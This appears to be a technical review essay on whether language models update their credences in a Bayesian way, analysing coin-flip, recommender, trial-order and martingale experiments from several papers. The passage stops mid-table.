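A coin is the cleanest test of updating because every possible bias gives a record of flips an exact probability. If the coin's bias never changes, the order of the flips doesn't matter, only the number of flips t and the number of heads n. Suppose the prior treats every bias θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior is then proportional to θ^n × (1−θ)^(t−n), and its mean is the correct probability of heads on the next flip:

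p(heads) = (1 + n) / (2 + t)

With a uniform prior, the estimated probability of heads is 50% before the first flip. After 15 heads in 20 flips, it is 16/22, or 73%. This is slightly below the observed 75% because the prior has the same effect as one extra head and one extra tail.

A stronger prior acts like a longer record of imaginary flips. Statisticians write a prior equivalent to α heads and β tails as Beta(α, β), so the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The correct probability of heads is then (α + n) / (α + β + t). The table shows how much more slowly this probability changes under stronger priors centred on a fair coin.

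| Prior | After 15 heads in 20 flips | After 150 heads in 200 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 73% | 75% |
| Beta(10, 10) | 63% | 73% |
| Beta(100, 100) | 52% | 63% |
| Beta(10000, 10000) | 50.02% | 50.2% |

*Large Language Bayes* (2025) uses exactly the prior in the last row in one of its example statistical models for a coin that its owner implies is ordinary. Most coins are very nearly fair, so a language model whose answer hardly moves after 15 heads in 20 flips might be ignoring the evidence, or it might be taking "a coin" to mean an ordinary coin.

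### A preference for heads

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models, including Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), Phi-2, Llama-3.1 (8 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMoE (7 billion). They tested most of them in both base and post-trained versions. They gave each model 50 unfinished sentences, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails".

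Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Tokenization may be part of the reason, since some models encode "heads" as one token and "tails" as two. Writing habits probably matter too. *japancolorado's shortform*, an informal forum note, suggests that people say "heads or tails" in that order and that "heads" is the more common word. The note describes a similar preference in newer chat models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly switched to tails when allowed to think first. Gupta and colleagues call these priors miscalibrated, which is true for coins but less clear for text. If writers report heads more often than tails, a model that predicts documents should favour heads as well.

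The researchers then stated the bias in the prompt, with sentences of the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on the base models, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever X was. The post-trained models did somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100, but still leaned towards heads.

Actual flips worked better than descriptions. With Llama-3.1, three flips in the prompt brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's bias, but a gap remained after 100 flips. By then, the estimate of a Bayesian with a uniform prior would typically be within four or five percentage points of the true bias.

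Gupta and colleagues ran the same tests on Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found no clear benefit from scale. With a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the largest model was mostly worse than the smaller ones. This is in some tension with Imran and colleagues' finding that larger base models update more coherently, although coherence with a model's own likelihoods is a different standard from accuracy about a coin's bias.

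### Wrong priors or wrong updates?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that their errors come mainly from poor priors, not poor updating. The study's design can't establish this conclusion, which, if correct, would support the theory that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference.

The prompt without flips reveals the average of a model's prior, for example 70% heads, but not its strength. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both give 70%, and after 20 heads in 100 flips the first gives 25% and the second 45%. Without a measure of strength, conservatism and a strong prior look the same. Suppose a model gives each flip only a fraction w of its proper weight. Its estimate is

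(α + w × n) / (α + β + w × t) = (α/w + n) / (α/w + β/w + t)

The right-hand side is the answer of a perfect Bayesian whose prior is 1/w times as strong. A model with the prior Beta(7, 3) that halves the weight of every flip will agree with a Bayesian whose prior is Beta(14, 6) after any sequence of flips (both give 28% after 20 heads in 100). More flips can't distinguish the two, because their formulas are the same. An experimenter would have to fix the strength of the prior, for instance by describing the box of coins from which this one came, and then check that the model had used the description. That check might well fail, since plainly stating the coin's bias had little effect on the base models' answers. It is also hard to attribute that result to a bad prior, because a sentence giving the coin's bias is itself evidence, and stronger evidence than a handful of flips.

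The paper's more direct evidence comes from a coin whose chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. Ordinary updating did not reproduce the models' probabilities, so Gupta and colleagues added a discount γ. At each new flip, they multiply the counts of heads and tails so far by γ, then add one to the count for the side that came up. A γ of 1 is ordinary updating, and a smaller γ gives older flips less weight. Updating with the discount matched some models' probabilities almost perfectly.

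Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, but most of the fitted values are substantial. The total of the counts rises toward 1/(1−γ), so the model never has more than that many flips' worth of evidence, and the newest flip's share of the estimate settles at 1−γ.

| Model | Fitted γ | Share of the newest flip | Evidence amounts to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, post-trained | 0.31 | 69% | 1.4 flips |
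| OLMoE | 0.33 | 67% | 1.5 flips |
| Llama-3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.47 | 53% | 1.9 flips |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 0.49 | 51% | 2.0 flips |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.69 | 31% | 3.2 flips |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% | 8.2 flips |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 0.88 | 12% | 8.4 flips |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 0.91 | 9% | 11.2 flips |

A Bayesian who assumes that the coin's bias is constant gives the hundredth flip about 1% of the weight in the estimate. Gupta and colleagues also say that post-training generally lowers γ, but the table has only three matched pairs, and in the Mistral pair post-training raises it.

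The discount also undermines the claim about priors. It applies to the prior's imaginary flips as well as the real ones, so even at the highest fitted γ, less than 1% of the prior's weight is left after 50 flips. A prior worth 100 flips would then count for less than one flip. By the researchers' own fit, a bad prior can explain errors early in the record but hardly any in the second half.

The updating could still be called correct if the discount is treated as part of the prior, as a belief about how processes behave over time. A reasoner who suspects that coins sometimes change should discount old flips, and in this experiment the coin did change. A coin with a constant bias would be a better test, because discounting would make the estimates visibly worse. With a coin fixed at 75%, the estimate of a Bayesian with a uniform prior has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points after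 100 flips, and this keeps shrinking with more flips. With γ at 0.88, the standard deviation would remain about 11 points however long the record, and with γ at 0.31, about 31 points.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a mechanism in attention, but found that the amount of attention a stretch of flips received was essentially uncorrelated with the quality of the estimate. They say they are asking whether the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

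### Larger models overshoot

BayesBench, a test suite by Samanta and colleagues at Meta and Columbia University, keeps the coin's bias constant. It tests seven open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on records of up to 100 flips from coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The prompt describes a coin "with an unknown bias" and asks the model to predict the next flip by answering A or B. BayesBench calculates the model's credence from the probabilities of these two letters and compares it with the result of the formula for a uniform prior. The prompt also gives the running totals of heads and tails, so the models don't have to count.

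The small models' estimates tend to stay near 0.5, which could be due to conservatism or a strong prior. The larger models' estimates follow the coin's bias more closely but are often too close to 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the good fit Gupta and colleagues reported depends heavily on circumstances.

One of those circumstances is the layout of the prompt. The smaller models answered differently when the flips came one per turn, with "Noted." as the model's reply to each, than when they came all at once. The difference shrank as the models got larger and was largest for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so Samanta and colleagues varied the number of flips per turn. The errors below are average distances from the correct probability, in percentage points, across the three coins.

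| Flips per turn | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

A model that ignored the flips and always answered 50% would be off by about 18 points. Qwen 3B did worse than that with one flip per turn and only slightly better with ten. Samanta and colleagues infer that the problem is how the prompt packs very short items into turns, not conversation as such. This is plausible, but the rise at 50 flips per turn and the fall at 100 have no obvious explanation, and the analysis covers a single weak model. It does show that an estimate of conservatism from one layout may not carry over to another, even when the evidence is identical.

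### A credence or a guess?

Giving the flips too much weight cannot produce the overshooting, although Samanta and colleagues describe it as overreaction. They relate it to earlier findings that post-training makes models overconfident, partly because it rewards answers that sound sure. But with a uniform prior, a model that counted every flip three times would answer (1 + 45)/(2 + 60), or 74%, after 15 heads in 20, and even unlimited weight on the flips would only raise the answer to 75%. A Beta prior can push the estimate beyond the observed proportion only if the prior's own mean is already beyond it. After 75 heads in 100, the correct answer is already 74.5%, so any overshoot large enough to see must have another source.

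A prior that allowed only heavily loaded coins would explain this result. If every coin landed heads either 5% or 95% of the time, the right estimate after 15 heads in 20 flips would be 95%. But that is a strange prior for coins, and a simpler explanation is that the model is answering a different question.

A model asked to "Predict the next flip" may name the more likely side. After 15 heads in 20, always answering heads will be right 73% of the time, while answering heads on a random 73% of occasions will be right only 60% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours a token probability near 100% for heads, even in a model whose credence is exactly 73%. The effect could also be smaller. If training tripled the log odds between the two letters, 73% would become 95%. A model might also read the question as asking which side the coin favours. After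 15 heads in 20, the correct credence that the coin favours heads is 98.7%, so an answer close to 1 would be correct for that question.

Gupta and colleagues have the model finish a sentence that reports a flip, which calls for a sample of what such a sentence would say, whereas Samanta and colleagues ask the model for a choice. This difference in wording, along with the difference in models, may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers.

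An experimenter can tell a guess from a credence without a record of flips by stating that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and checking whether the model's probability for heads is near 60%, as a credence would be, or near 100%, as a guess would be. The closest published result is Gupta and colleagues' finding that post-trained models matched the stated bias best at 0% and 100%. A guessing model would do well there because guesses and credences coincide at those values, but the finding could also have other explanations. Records of flips from a fair coin offer another check, since a guessing model's probability should swing from one extreme to the other whenever the lead switches between heads and tails. The average over many records would still be close to 50%, so individual records would be more revealing than averages.

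*B-score* (2025) reports that when language models are asked for a random answer repeatedly in one conversation, they partly correct their tendency to favour one answer. A token probability read late in such a conversation would partly reflect the model's earlier answers. BayesBench avoids this problem in the coin test because the model's earlier replies were all "Noted."

Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions elicit a distribution over answers rather than reading out an internal belief. For the coin, that caveat could change the main conclusion. The small models update too little under either interpretation, since they don't confidently pick a side even when the evidence clearly favours one. The large models seem to update too much, but their answers might not reflect an error in updating.

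### Inferring the hidden cause without predicting the outcome

The other parts of BayesBench add a hidden cause behind the evidence. In the recommender task, a model sees up to 50 film ratings by one user and has to identify which of four types of viewer the user is and predict how the user will rate another film. Samanta and colleagues derived the types from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The prompt gives each type's share of users (12%, 18%, 28% and 42%) and each type's average rating of the 50 films. Replacing film titles with labels such as "Item 14" did not change the trends, so knowledge of films does not explain them.

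The task is hard but feasible, since the Bayesian reference identifies the right type 82% of the time after 20 ratings, compared with 25% by chance. Samanta and colleagues measure how far a model's distribution is from the reference using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two distributions assign. They report it on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for no overlap.

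| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models are better at inferring the type, though still far from the reference, but worse at giving a distribution for the next rating. Samanta and colleagues call this a gap between inferring the hidden structure and using it. They tested this by naming the model's own most probable type in the prompt before asking for the rating, which reduced the error modestly and only for some models.

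The guessing explanation fits these numbers too. A model that puts all its probability on one rating is at a distance of 100 minus the percentage that the reference gives to that rating. Qwen 32B's distance of 65.7 is what a model would get by putting all its probability on a rating with a 34% chance. A small model that spreads its probability over several ratings because it is uncertain can easily come closer to the reference. The explanation also fits the finding that the error in stars, as opposed to the distance between distributions, generally fell or levelled off as ratings accumulated. So part of the gap may come from asking "What rating will this user give?" and treating the answer as a full distribution. This cannot explain the whole gap, because a model that used the type well should not gain anything from being told its own conclusion.

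The last two tasks use ordinary language, which has no exact likelihoods, so Samanta and colleagues could only compare the models' answers with a label. For the social judgment task, they took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The models received each story piece by piece, either as plain segments or from a simulated user in conversation. They gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when the story came in conversation. The difference was greatest early, when the segments were mostly background, and it shrank for the larger models as more damaging facts came in.

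Whether the simulated user was neutral, apologetic or defensive made no significant difference to the final verdict, averaged over both kinds of case, but it did affect what the models wrote. They argued against a user's justified self-blame in 6% to 20% of turns when the user was apologetic, and in 5% or fewer otherwise. These results don't establish how far the probabilities should have moved, since a Reddit vote is only a rough guide to who was in the wrong. But the facts were the same in both formats, so the probabilities must have moved incorrectly in at least one of them.

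In the medical task, which has a similar structure, a simulated patient describes symptoms over several turns. The model judges how urgent the case is and whether the patient is reporting accurately, exaggerating, downplaying symptoms or fixed on a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 80%. This hardly improved their judgments of urgency, and the average error in urgency stayed roughly flat as symptoms accumulated. Stating the inferred style in the prompt did reduce the error for several of the medium and large models.

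Even with patients who reported accurately, the models pushed intermediate cases towards the extremes. They classed nearly all the emergencies correctly, but they also classed between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases as emergencies. The smaller models raised cases that only called for observation to "urgent", while the larger ones lowered them to "routine". As with the social judgments, conversation changed the answers. For five of the seven models, getting the symptoms in conversation with an accurate patient instead of as plain segments lowered the probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 percentage points. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

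## Whether the order of the evidence changes the answer

The coin experiments could not distinguish weak updating from a strong prior, because nobody knew how strong the models' priors were. Changing the order of the flips avoids this problem. If a coin's bias is constant, a Bayesian must reach the same credence from the same flips in any order, whatever their prior.

### From exchangeability to the martingale property

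Under a uniform prior over a coin's bias, flips are exchangeable, meaning that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. Heads followed by tails has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does tails followed by heads. By a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti, forecasts for an infinite series of flips are exchangeable if and only if they come from updating some prior over the coin's bias.

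The martingale property follows in two steps. Exchangeability lets the next two flips trade places, so, given the flips so far, heads must be as probable on the flip after next as on the next one:

p(next is heads | past) = p(flip after next is heads | past)

The right-hand side can be split according to how the next flip turns out:

p(flip after next is heads | past) = Σ over outcomes y of p(next is y | past) × p(flip after next is heads | past, y)

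A Bayesian forecaster's present forecast equals the average of the forecasts it could hold after the next flip, weighted by their present chances. For example, under a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the forecast probability of heads after one head is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the weighted average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Forecasts can form a martingale even when the order of the evidence matters. One example uses the discount that Gupta and colleagues fitted to their models, with γ = 0.5 and starting counts of one head and one tail. The forecast for heads is 37.5% after heads then tails, but 62.5% after tails then heads. After one head, the forecast is 75%, so the next forecast has a 75% chance of being 87.5% and a 25% chance of being 37.5%, which averages to 75%. A model that forgets old evidence in this way would therefore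 pass a test for drift in its average forecast.

### When order should matter

The order of the evidence does not change its total likelihood ratio, even if the items depend on each other, provided that the order itself carries no information. Credences partway through may differ, since a reader who has seen only the strongest third of the evidence should hold a different credence from one who has seen only the weakest third.

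The order of the evidence often carries information. Recent flips deserve more weight if the coin may have changed, as it did halfway through Gupta and colleagues' test. Moving the note "the previous reading came from a faulty instrument" changes which reading it discredits. What an advocate presents first may also reveal which evidence they think is best. An order effect is an error only if the experimenter has ruled out such reasons and the prompt makes this clear.

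### Drift in a model's own continuations

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) motivates its tests with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and repeatedly uses a language model to generate the other 50, to see whether the trial is likely to succeed. The generated patients contain no new information, so on average they should not change the forecast. If they do, the model's predictions have changed without new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

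In their coin experiment, the prompt stated that the tosses were independent and had the same unknown probability, and then listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. Each model continued the list 200 times. Falck and colleagues calculated three statistics from the continuations:

- drift, the difference between the share of heads in the first and second halves;
- dependence, which checks whether flips far apart are as strongly related as neighbours, as exchangeability requires;
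- spread, the variation in the share of heads from one continuation to another, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the coin's bias.

They compared drift and dependence with the 95% range that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would produce. The models were Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released by 2023.

After observing 50 flips, most models stayed within the range when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. More models fell outside it when they generated 100. When Llama-2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after observing 100, both drifted steadily towards the outcome coded as 1.

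Even a small deviation can make a model fail these tests. For a nearly fair coin, 200 continuations of 100 flips can reveal a drift of about 1.4 percentage points between the halves, but with 25 flips each, the drift must be about 2.8 points to be detected. Some of the extra failures in longer continuations may therefore come from the test being more sensitive. Small errors also accumulate, so if a continuation has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, 63% of continuations go wrong within 100 flips. Falck and colleagues limited most of their tests to short continuations for this reason, and removed outliers. Neither greater sensitivity nor accumulated error explains a persistent drift in one direction over 1,000 flips.

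The models did worse with numbers drawn from a normal distribution with unit variance and an unknown mean. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, although many passed when it was 0. But GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71, while a Bayesian's predictions must have a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance of the draws. A model can therefore pass a martingale test while using the wrong likelihood. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a version that used written records of patients' fevers and diagnoses.

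The spread should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. It shrank more slowly than that for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was too confident after few flips and too uncertain after many. A strong prior near the true bias could explain the early confidence but not the later uncertainty, so Falck and colleagues think any single prior is unlikely to fit. Forgetting old flips would slow the shrinkage, but it doesn't explain the ranking of the models, because Gupta and colleagues estimated that the Mistral base model discounts old flips fairly heavily.

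Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of flips from coins with random biases improved its results, though it still failed some checks. This roughly fits the log-loss argument, since training on exchangeable data rewards exchangeable forecasts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models tested, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning hurt their results, but with only two such models, the evidence is suggestive at best.

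Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right about exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data in these models. Their results are weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' theory, whose hidden Markov model isn't exactly exchangeable, and models could still be approximately Bayesian over short stretches.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

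Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact exchangeability fails and ask how much the failure costs. They measure the cost as excess log loss, the extra loss that a model incurs compared with a Bayesian forecaster. If the same evidence can come in many orders, the excess has two parts:

average excess for one ordering = excess of the order-averaged forecast + cost of order

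The order-averaged forecast is the mean of the model's forecasts over the possible orders of the evidence. The loss due to order is never negative, and it is zero only if reordering leaves the forecast unchanged.

Suppose the correct forecast is 73%, and a model gives 63% for half the orders of the evidence and 83% for the other half. The average of its forecasts is correct, so all of its log loss above that of the correct forecast comes from the effect of order. By this measure, the effect of a 20-point swing is small, at 0.039 bits per prediction. For comparison, even a perfect forecaster has an expected log loss of one bit per flip when predicting a fair coin.

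Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on sequences of zeros and ones, using a Bayesian reference with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. After 256 symbols, the excess for a single ordering was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. For forecasts averaged over orderings, it was 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits. Averaging seems to remove about nine tenths of the excess, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of figures measure the KL divergence in opposite directions.

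The numbers are small partly because of the unit. The 7-billion-parameter model's single-order forecasts differed from the Bayesian ones by about four percentage points on average. The share of heads in 256 flips of a fair coin has a standard deviation of about three points, so the model added an error at least as large as the remaining sampling error. A sequence of 256 symbols is also an easy test of Bayesian inference, because by then the prior hardly matters and reporting the observed frequency works almost as well. Chlon and colleagues make this point too and add tests with less data. In those tests, the models' forecasts are clearly closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequency, which gives zero probability to any symbol not yet seen. But with four possible symbols and only four observations, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecast was still 0.116 bits from the Bayesian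 one after averaging over orders, which removes the variation between orders but not any error common to all of them.

Chlon and colleagues attribute the order effect to position encodings, the signals that mark each token's place in a transformer's input. They changed these signals in Qwen2.5 7B without changing its weights or the text. When they restarted the position count for every example, the variance of the forecasts across orders fell by a factor of 21, from 0.0051 to 0.00024, which means the standard deviation fell from about 7 percentage points to 1.6. But the forecasts became slightly worse, with log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636 in natural-log units. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, restarting the count raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because the task depended on identifying which example came first.

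They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. Without a position encoding, order had no effect, which the design guaranteed, as it did for Müller and colleagues' transformer. With any of four common encodings, the variance was between 10^-8 and 10^-6. They present this as proof that the encoding is the source of the problem, but even the largest variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only a tenth of a percentage point, compared with 7 points for Qwen. A position encoding makes order effects possible, but training seems to determine their size. A network trained only on exchangeable sequences learns to ignore position almost completely, while a language model is trained on text in which position usually matters.

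A simple linear model can recover the observed frequency of ones, which doesn't depend on their order, fairly well from Qwen's internal activations (R² of 0.90). When Chlon and colleagues transplanted the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another, the second prompt's output moved 85% to 88% of the way to the first's. Both the counts and position therefore influence the forecast.

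This reply supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests. A user who submits a prompt gets the forecast for one order, and can obtain the average over orders only by running the prompt many times with the evidence reordered. Averaging over orders would also make any forecaster exchangeable with respect to the observed data, however badly it weighed the evidence, so the argument depends on the match with the Bayesian reference. Averaging does not rebut the earlier finding of drift either, because Falck and colleagues had already shuffled the observed flips before each continuation in those tests. The reply still supports the useful claim that, over a long series of predictions, the models' average loss can be close to a Bayesian's even though individual forecasts depend on arbitrary choices of order.

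### Answering the same question repeatedly

A model can also drift when it answers ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B to answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, one letter per line. They measured the probabilities of the letters at each step. The model's previous answers are not evidence about the question, because the model generated them itself. They may shift the probabilities in a single run, but the average over many runs should stay constant.

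On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this early shift to a simulation's burn-in, the period before it reaches equilibrium, and regard the settled probabilities as the model's true belief.

The accuracy figures make this interpretation doubtful. They compare Llama's direct answers with the answers it favours over a long run of repetitions.

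| Test | Direct question | Repeated answers | Repeated answers after five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |

Without seeds, the model's probabilities settled at values much worse than its initial ones. Settling is also weak evidence of coherence. Many random processes in which each step depends only on the last few reach a stable average without satisfying the martingale property. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for coherence.

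The seeds in the last column are answers the model gave to the plain question in separate runs. Placing five of them in the prompt reduced the drift and restored the accuracy. This probably works because the seeds show how often the model would give each answer when asked normally, and the model continues from those proportions instead of from whatever the unusual instruction suggests.

The other remedy is fine-tuning with a self-consistency loss, which penalises differences between the model's early and later probabilities in a run, whether or not the later ones are correct. It reduced drift more than seeding did, and combining the two reduced it most. Neither remedy reliably made the probabilities more accurate. On CommonsenseQA, the calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.11 for direct questions, 0.20 with five seeds, and 0.07 with five seeds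 and fine-tuning. On TinyMMLU, it fell from 0.25 to 0.13 with seeds alone, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 0.16.

### Strong evidence followed by weak

Verbal evidence is harder to test than coin flips because its likelihoods are unknown, but an experimenter can still shuffle the items and compare the answers. The effect of order varies widely in size. Chlon and colleagues reordered the eight worked examples before each of 1,200 exam questions, and the probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across orders. They also reordered passages of evidence in about 3,000 factual questions, where averaging over orders reduced log loss by 0.10 per token for Qwen2.5 7B and only 0.01 for Llama-3.1 8B. Judgments of biological evidence also show a first-position effect, which a later section covers.

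Cheng and colleagues studied the effect of evidence order in simulated trials. They divided trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how strongly each supported or contradicted guilt. Six models, from Llama-3.1 8B to GPT-5, then acted as the court, receiving the evidence cumulatively over three rounds and deciding in each round whether to convict. In the prosecution order, the evidence most favourable to conviction came first, and in the defence order it came last.

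In the first round, GPT-5, when told to update by Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases in the prosecution order and 22% in the defence order. The two groups had seen different evidence at that point, so the gap isn't an order effect. Only the third round, when both groups have seen all the evidence, tests whether order matters. Cheng and colleagues report that conviction rates remained higher in the prosecution order, with and without instructions to be Bayesian, and that they fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong. They describe this as a primacy bias, in which the models form a judgement early and give less weight to later evidence that conflicts with it.

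Primacy can explain why the first items have a lasting influence, but it can't explain the fall, because a court that ignored later evidence would keep convicting. The fall suggests that the models average the evidence instead of adding it up, so that a weak item dilutes a strong one. Suppose the credence in guilt starts at 50%, and two independent items point to guilt, with likelihood ratios of 9 and 1.5. The table shows the credence after each item under four rules, all applied to the log likelihood ratios.

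| Rule | Strong first, then weak | Weak first, then strong |
|---|---|---|
| Add (Bayesian) | 90%, then 93% | 60%, then 93% |
| Add, with half weight on the later item | 90%, then 92% | 60%, then 82% |
| Average equally | 90%, then 79% | 60%, then 79% |
| Average, with double weight on the first item | 90%, then 83% | 60%, then 73% |

Only averaging makes the credence fall when a weak item is added to a strong one, and the final credence differs between orders only if the items have unequal weights. The last rule combines averaging with primacy and produces both patterns that Cheng and colleagues report. The two explanations can therefore both be true, and primacy alone does not explain both patterns.

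The fall may also be consistent with Bayesian updating. Cheng and colleagues sorted the items by how much they favoured conviction, and some items contradict guilt. If those came last in the prosecution order, a Bayesian court would convict less often after hearing them. Even a weak item that points to guilt can reasonably lower the court's credence in guilt if it expected the prosecution to have something better. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, which they call the weak evidence effect. Conviction rates are also hard to interpret because a small change in credence can reverse the verdict in a close case.

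An experiment could settle much of this by giving the model a strong item of evidence, then a weak but clearly incriminating one, and telling it that the order is random. If the model's credence still fell after the weak item, averaging would be the likely cause. For now, the final gap between the two orders is good evidence of an order effect, but the fall in credence could be an error, a correct response, or a mixture of the two.

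### Predicting which way reasoning will move a credence

The martingale property also applies to a model that reasons before answering. If its credence starts at 70%, further reasoning may raise or lower it, but the direction should not be predictable from the starting credence. *Martingale Score* (He et al., 2025) measures this by recording a model's credence before and after reasoning on many questions and regressing the change on the starting credence. A Bayesian would have a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He et al. call belief entrenchment, while a negative slope means that credences move back towards the middle.

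They found positive slopes across many models and in several domains, including forecasts of events and reviews of academic papers. The measurement doesn't require correct answers, so it works for questions where nobody knows how far a credence should have moved. Random error in the starting credence lowers the slope, so it cannot create a false appearance of entrenchment.

However, a positive slope does not show whether the initial or the final credence is wrong. Suppose a model first answers 60% on some questions and 40% on others, and reasoning then moves these answers to the correct 65% and 35%. The slope is 0.5, even though the reasoning only corrected answers that were too cautious. The slope would be the same if 60% and 40% had been correct and reasoning had made the model overconfident. Where the answers are known, accuracy can separate the two cases, and He and colleagues report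 that the score predicts accuracy on such questions. Questions of value have no such check, so a positive slope there shows only that the model could have predicted how its credence would change.

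## Checking a model's updates against its own likelihoods

Shuffling the evidence in a trial can reveal that a model is inconsistent, but not how far its credence should have moved. To calculate that, an experimenter can ask the model for its prior and likelihoods and apply Bayes' rule. Comparing the model's actual update with this self-consistency reference still tests only coherence.

### Why the questions go in separate conversations

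If all the questions came in one conversation, the model could use its earlier answers to calculate a matching posterior. The test would then measure its arithmetic rather than whether evidence shifts its credence by the right amount. Separate conversations prevent this but make the test harder. Filbry and colleagues found that credences from different conversations often broke elementary rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

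Checking a model against its stated probabilities is also less informative when it gives the evidence a probability of zero under one hypothesis. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a series of psychological experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, and compares their stated posteriors with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In one experiment the two were close, though the differences were statistically significant. In another, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite because of such zeros. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 100% from any prior above zero, so the test no longer measures how well a model weighs evidence. Even so, about a quarter of GPT-4o's posteriors were below 95%, and finite likelihood ratios can explain at most one percentage point of that share.

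### Shakespeare or Austen

Token probabilities avoid the problem of infinite ratios because an output layer gives every phrase at least a small probability. Imran and colleagues use them to test base models, and one of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite novelist. Each text begins with the same sentence about literary styles, and a fresh copy of the model scores one phrase in each:

- for the prior, "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is";
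- for the likelihood, "social observers" after "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading", and again with Shakespeare in place of Austen;
- for the posterior, each author's name after "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is".

There are countless other authors the text could name, so Imran and colleagues work with the odds between two candidates, which makes the overall probability of the evidence cancel out. For each pair they calculate two quantities:

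expected update = log [p(evidence | Austen) / p(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

As an invented example, suppose the model's prior odds for Austen over Shakespeare are 1 to 2, and it assigns "social observers" six times as much probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The posterior odds should then be 3 to 1. If the model gives 1.5 to 1, its odds have moved by a factor of 3 instead of 6, or by 4.8 decibans instead of 7.8.

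The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates over all comparisons. The update gradient is the slope when observed updates are regressed on expected ones, and it estimates the evidence coefficient b. A perfectly coherent model would score 1 on both.

Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write the test material for ten categories, including novelists and schools of philosophy. Each category has at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening texts, some unrelated to the category. This gave 6,460 comparisons, but they are far from independent. Five candidates form ten pairs, and four of the log ratios determine the other six, so each model's score depends on only about 200 pieces of evidence. The models came from five families and had at most about 14.8 billion parameters. The table gives a smaller and a larger model from each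 family. Its last column converts the gradient into the factor by which evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would multiply the odds.

| Model | BCC | Updates in the expected direction | Update gradient | Factor for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
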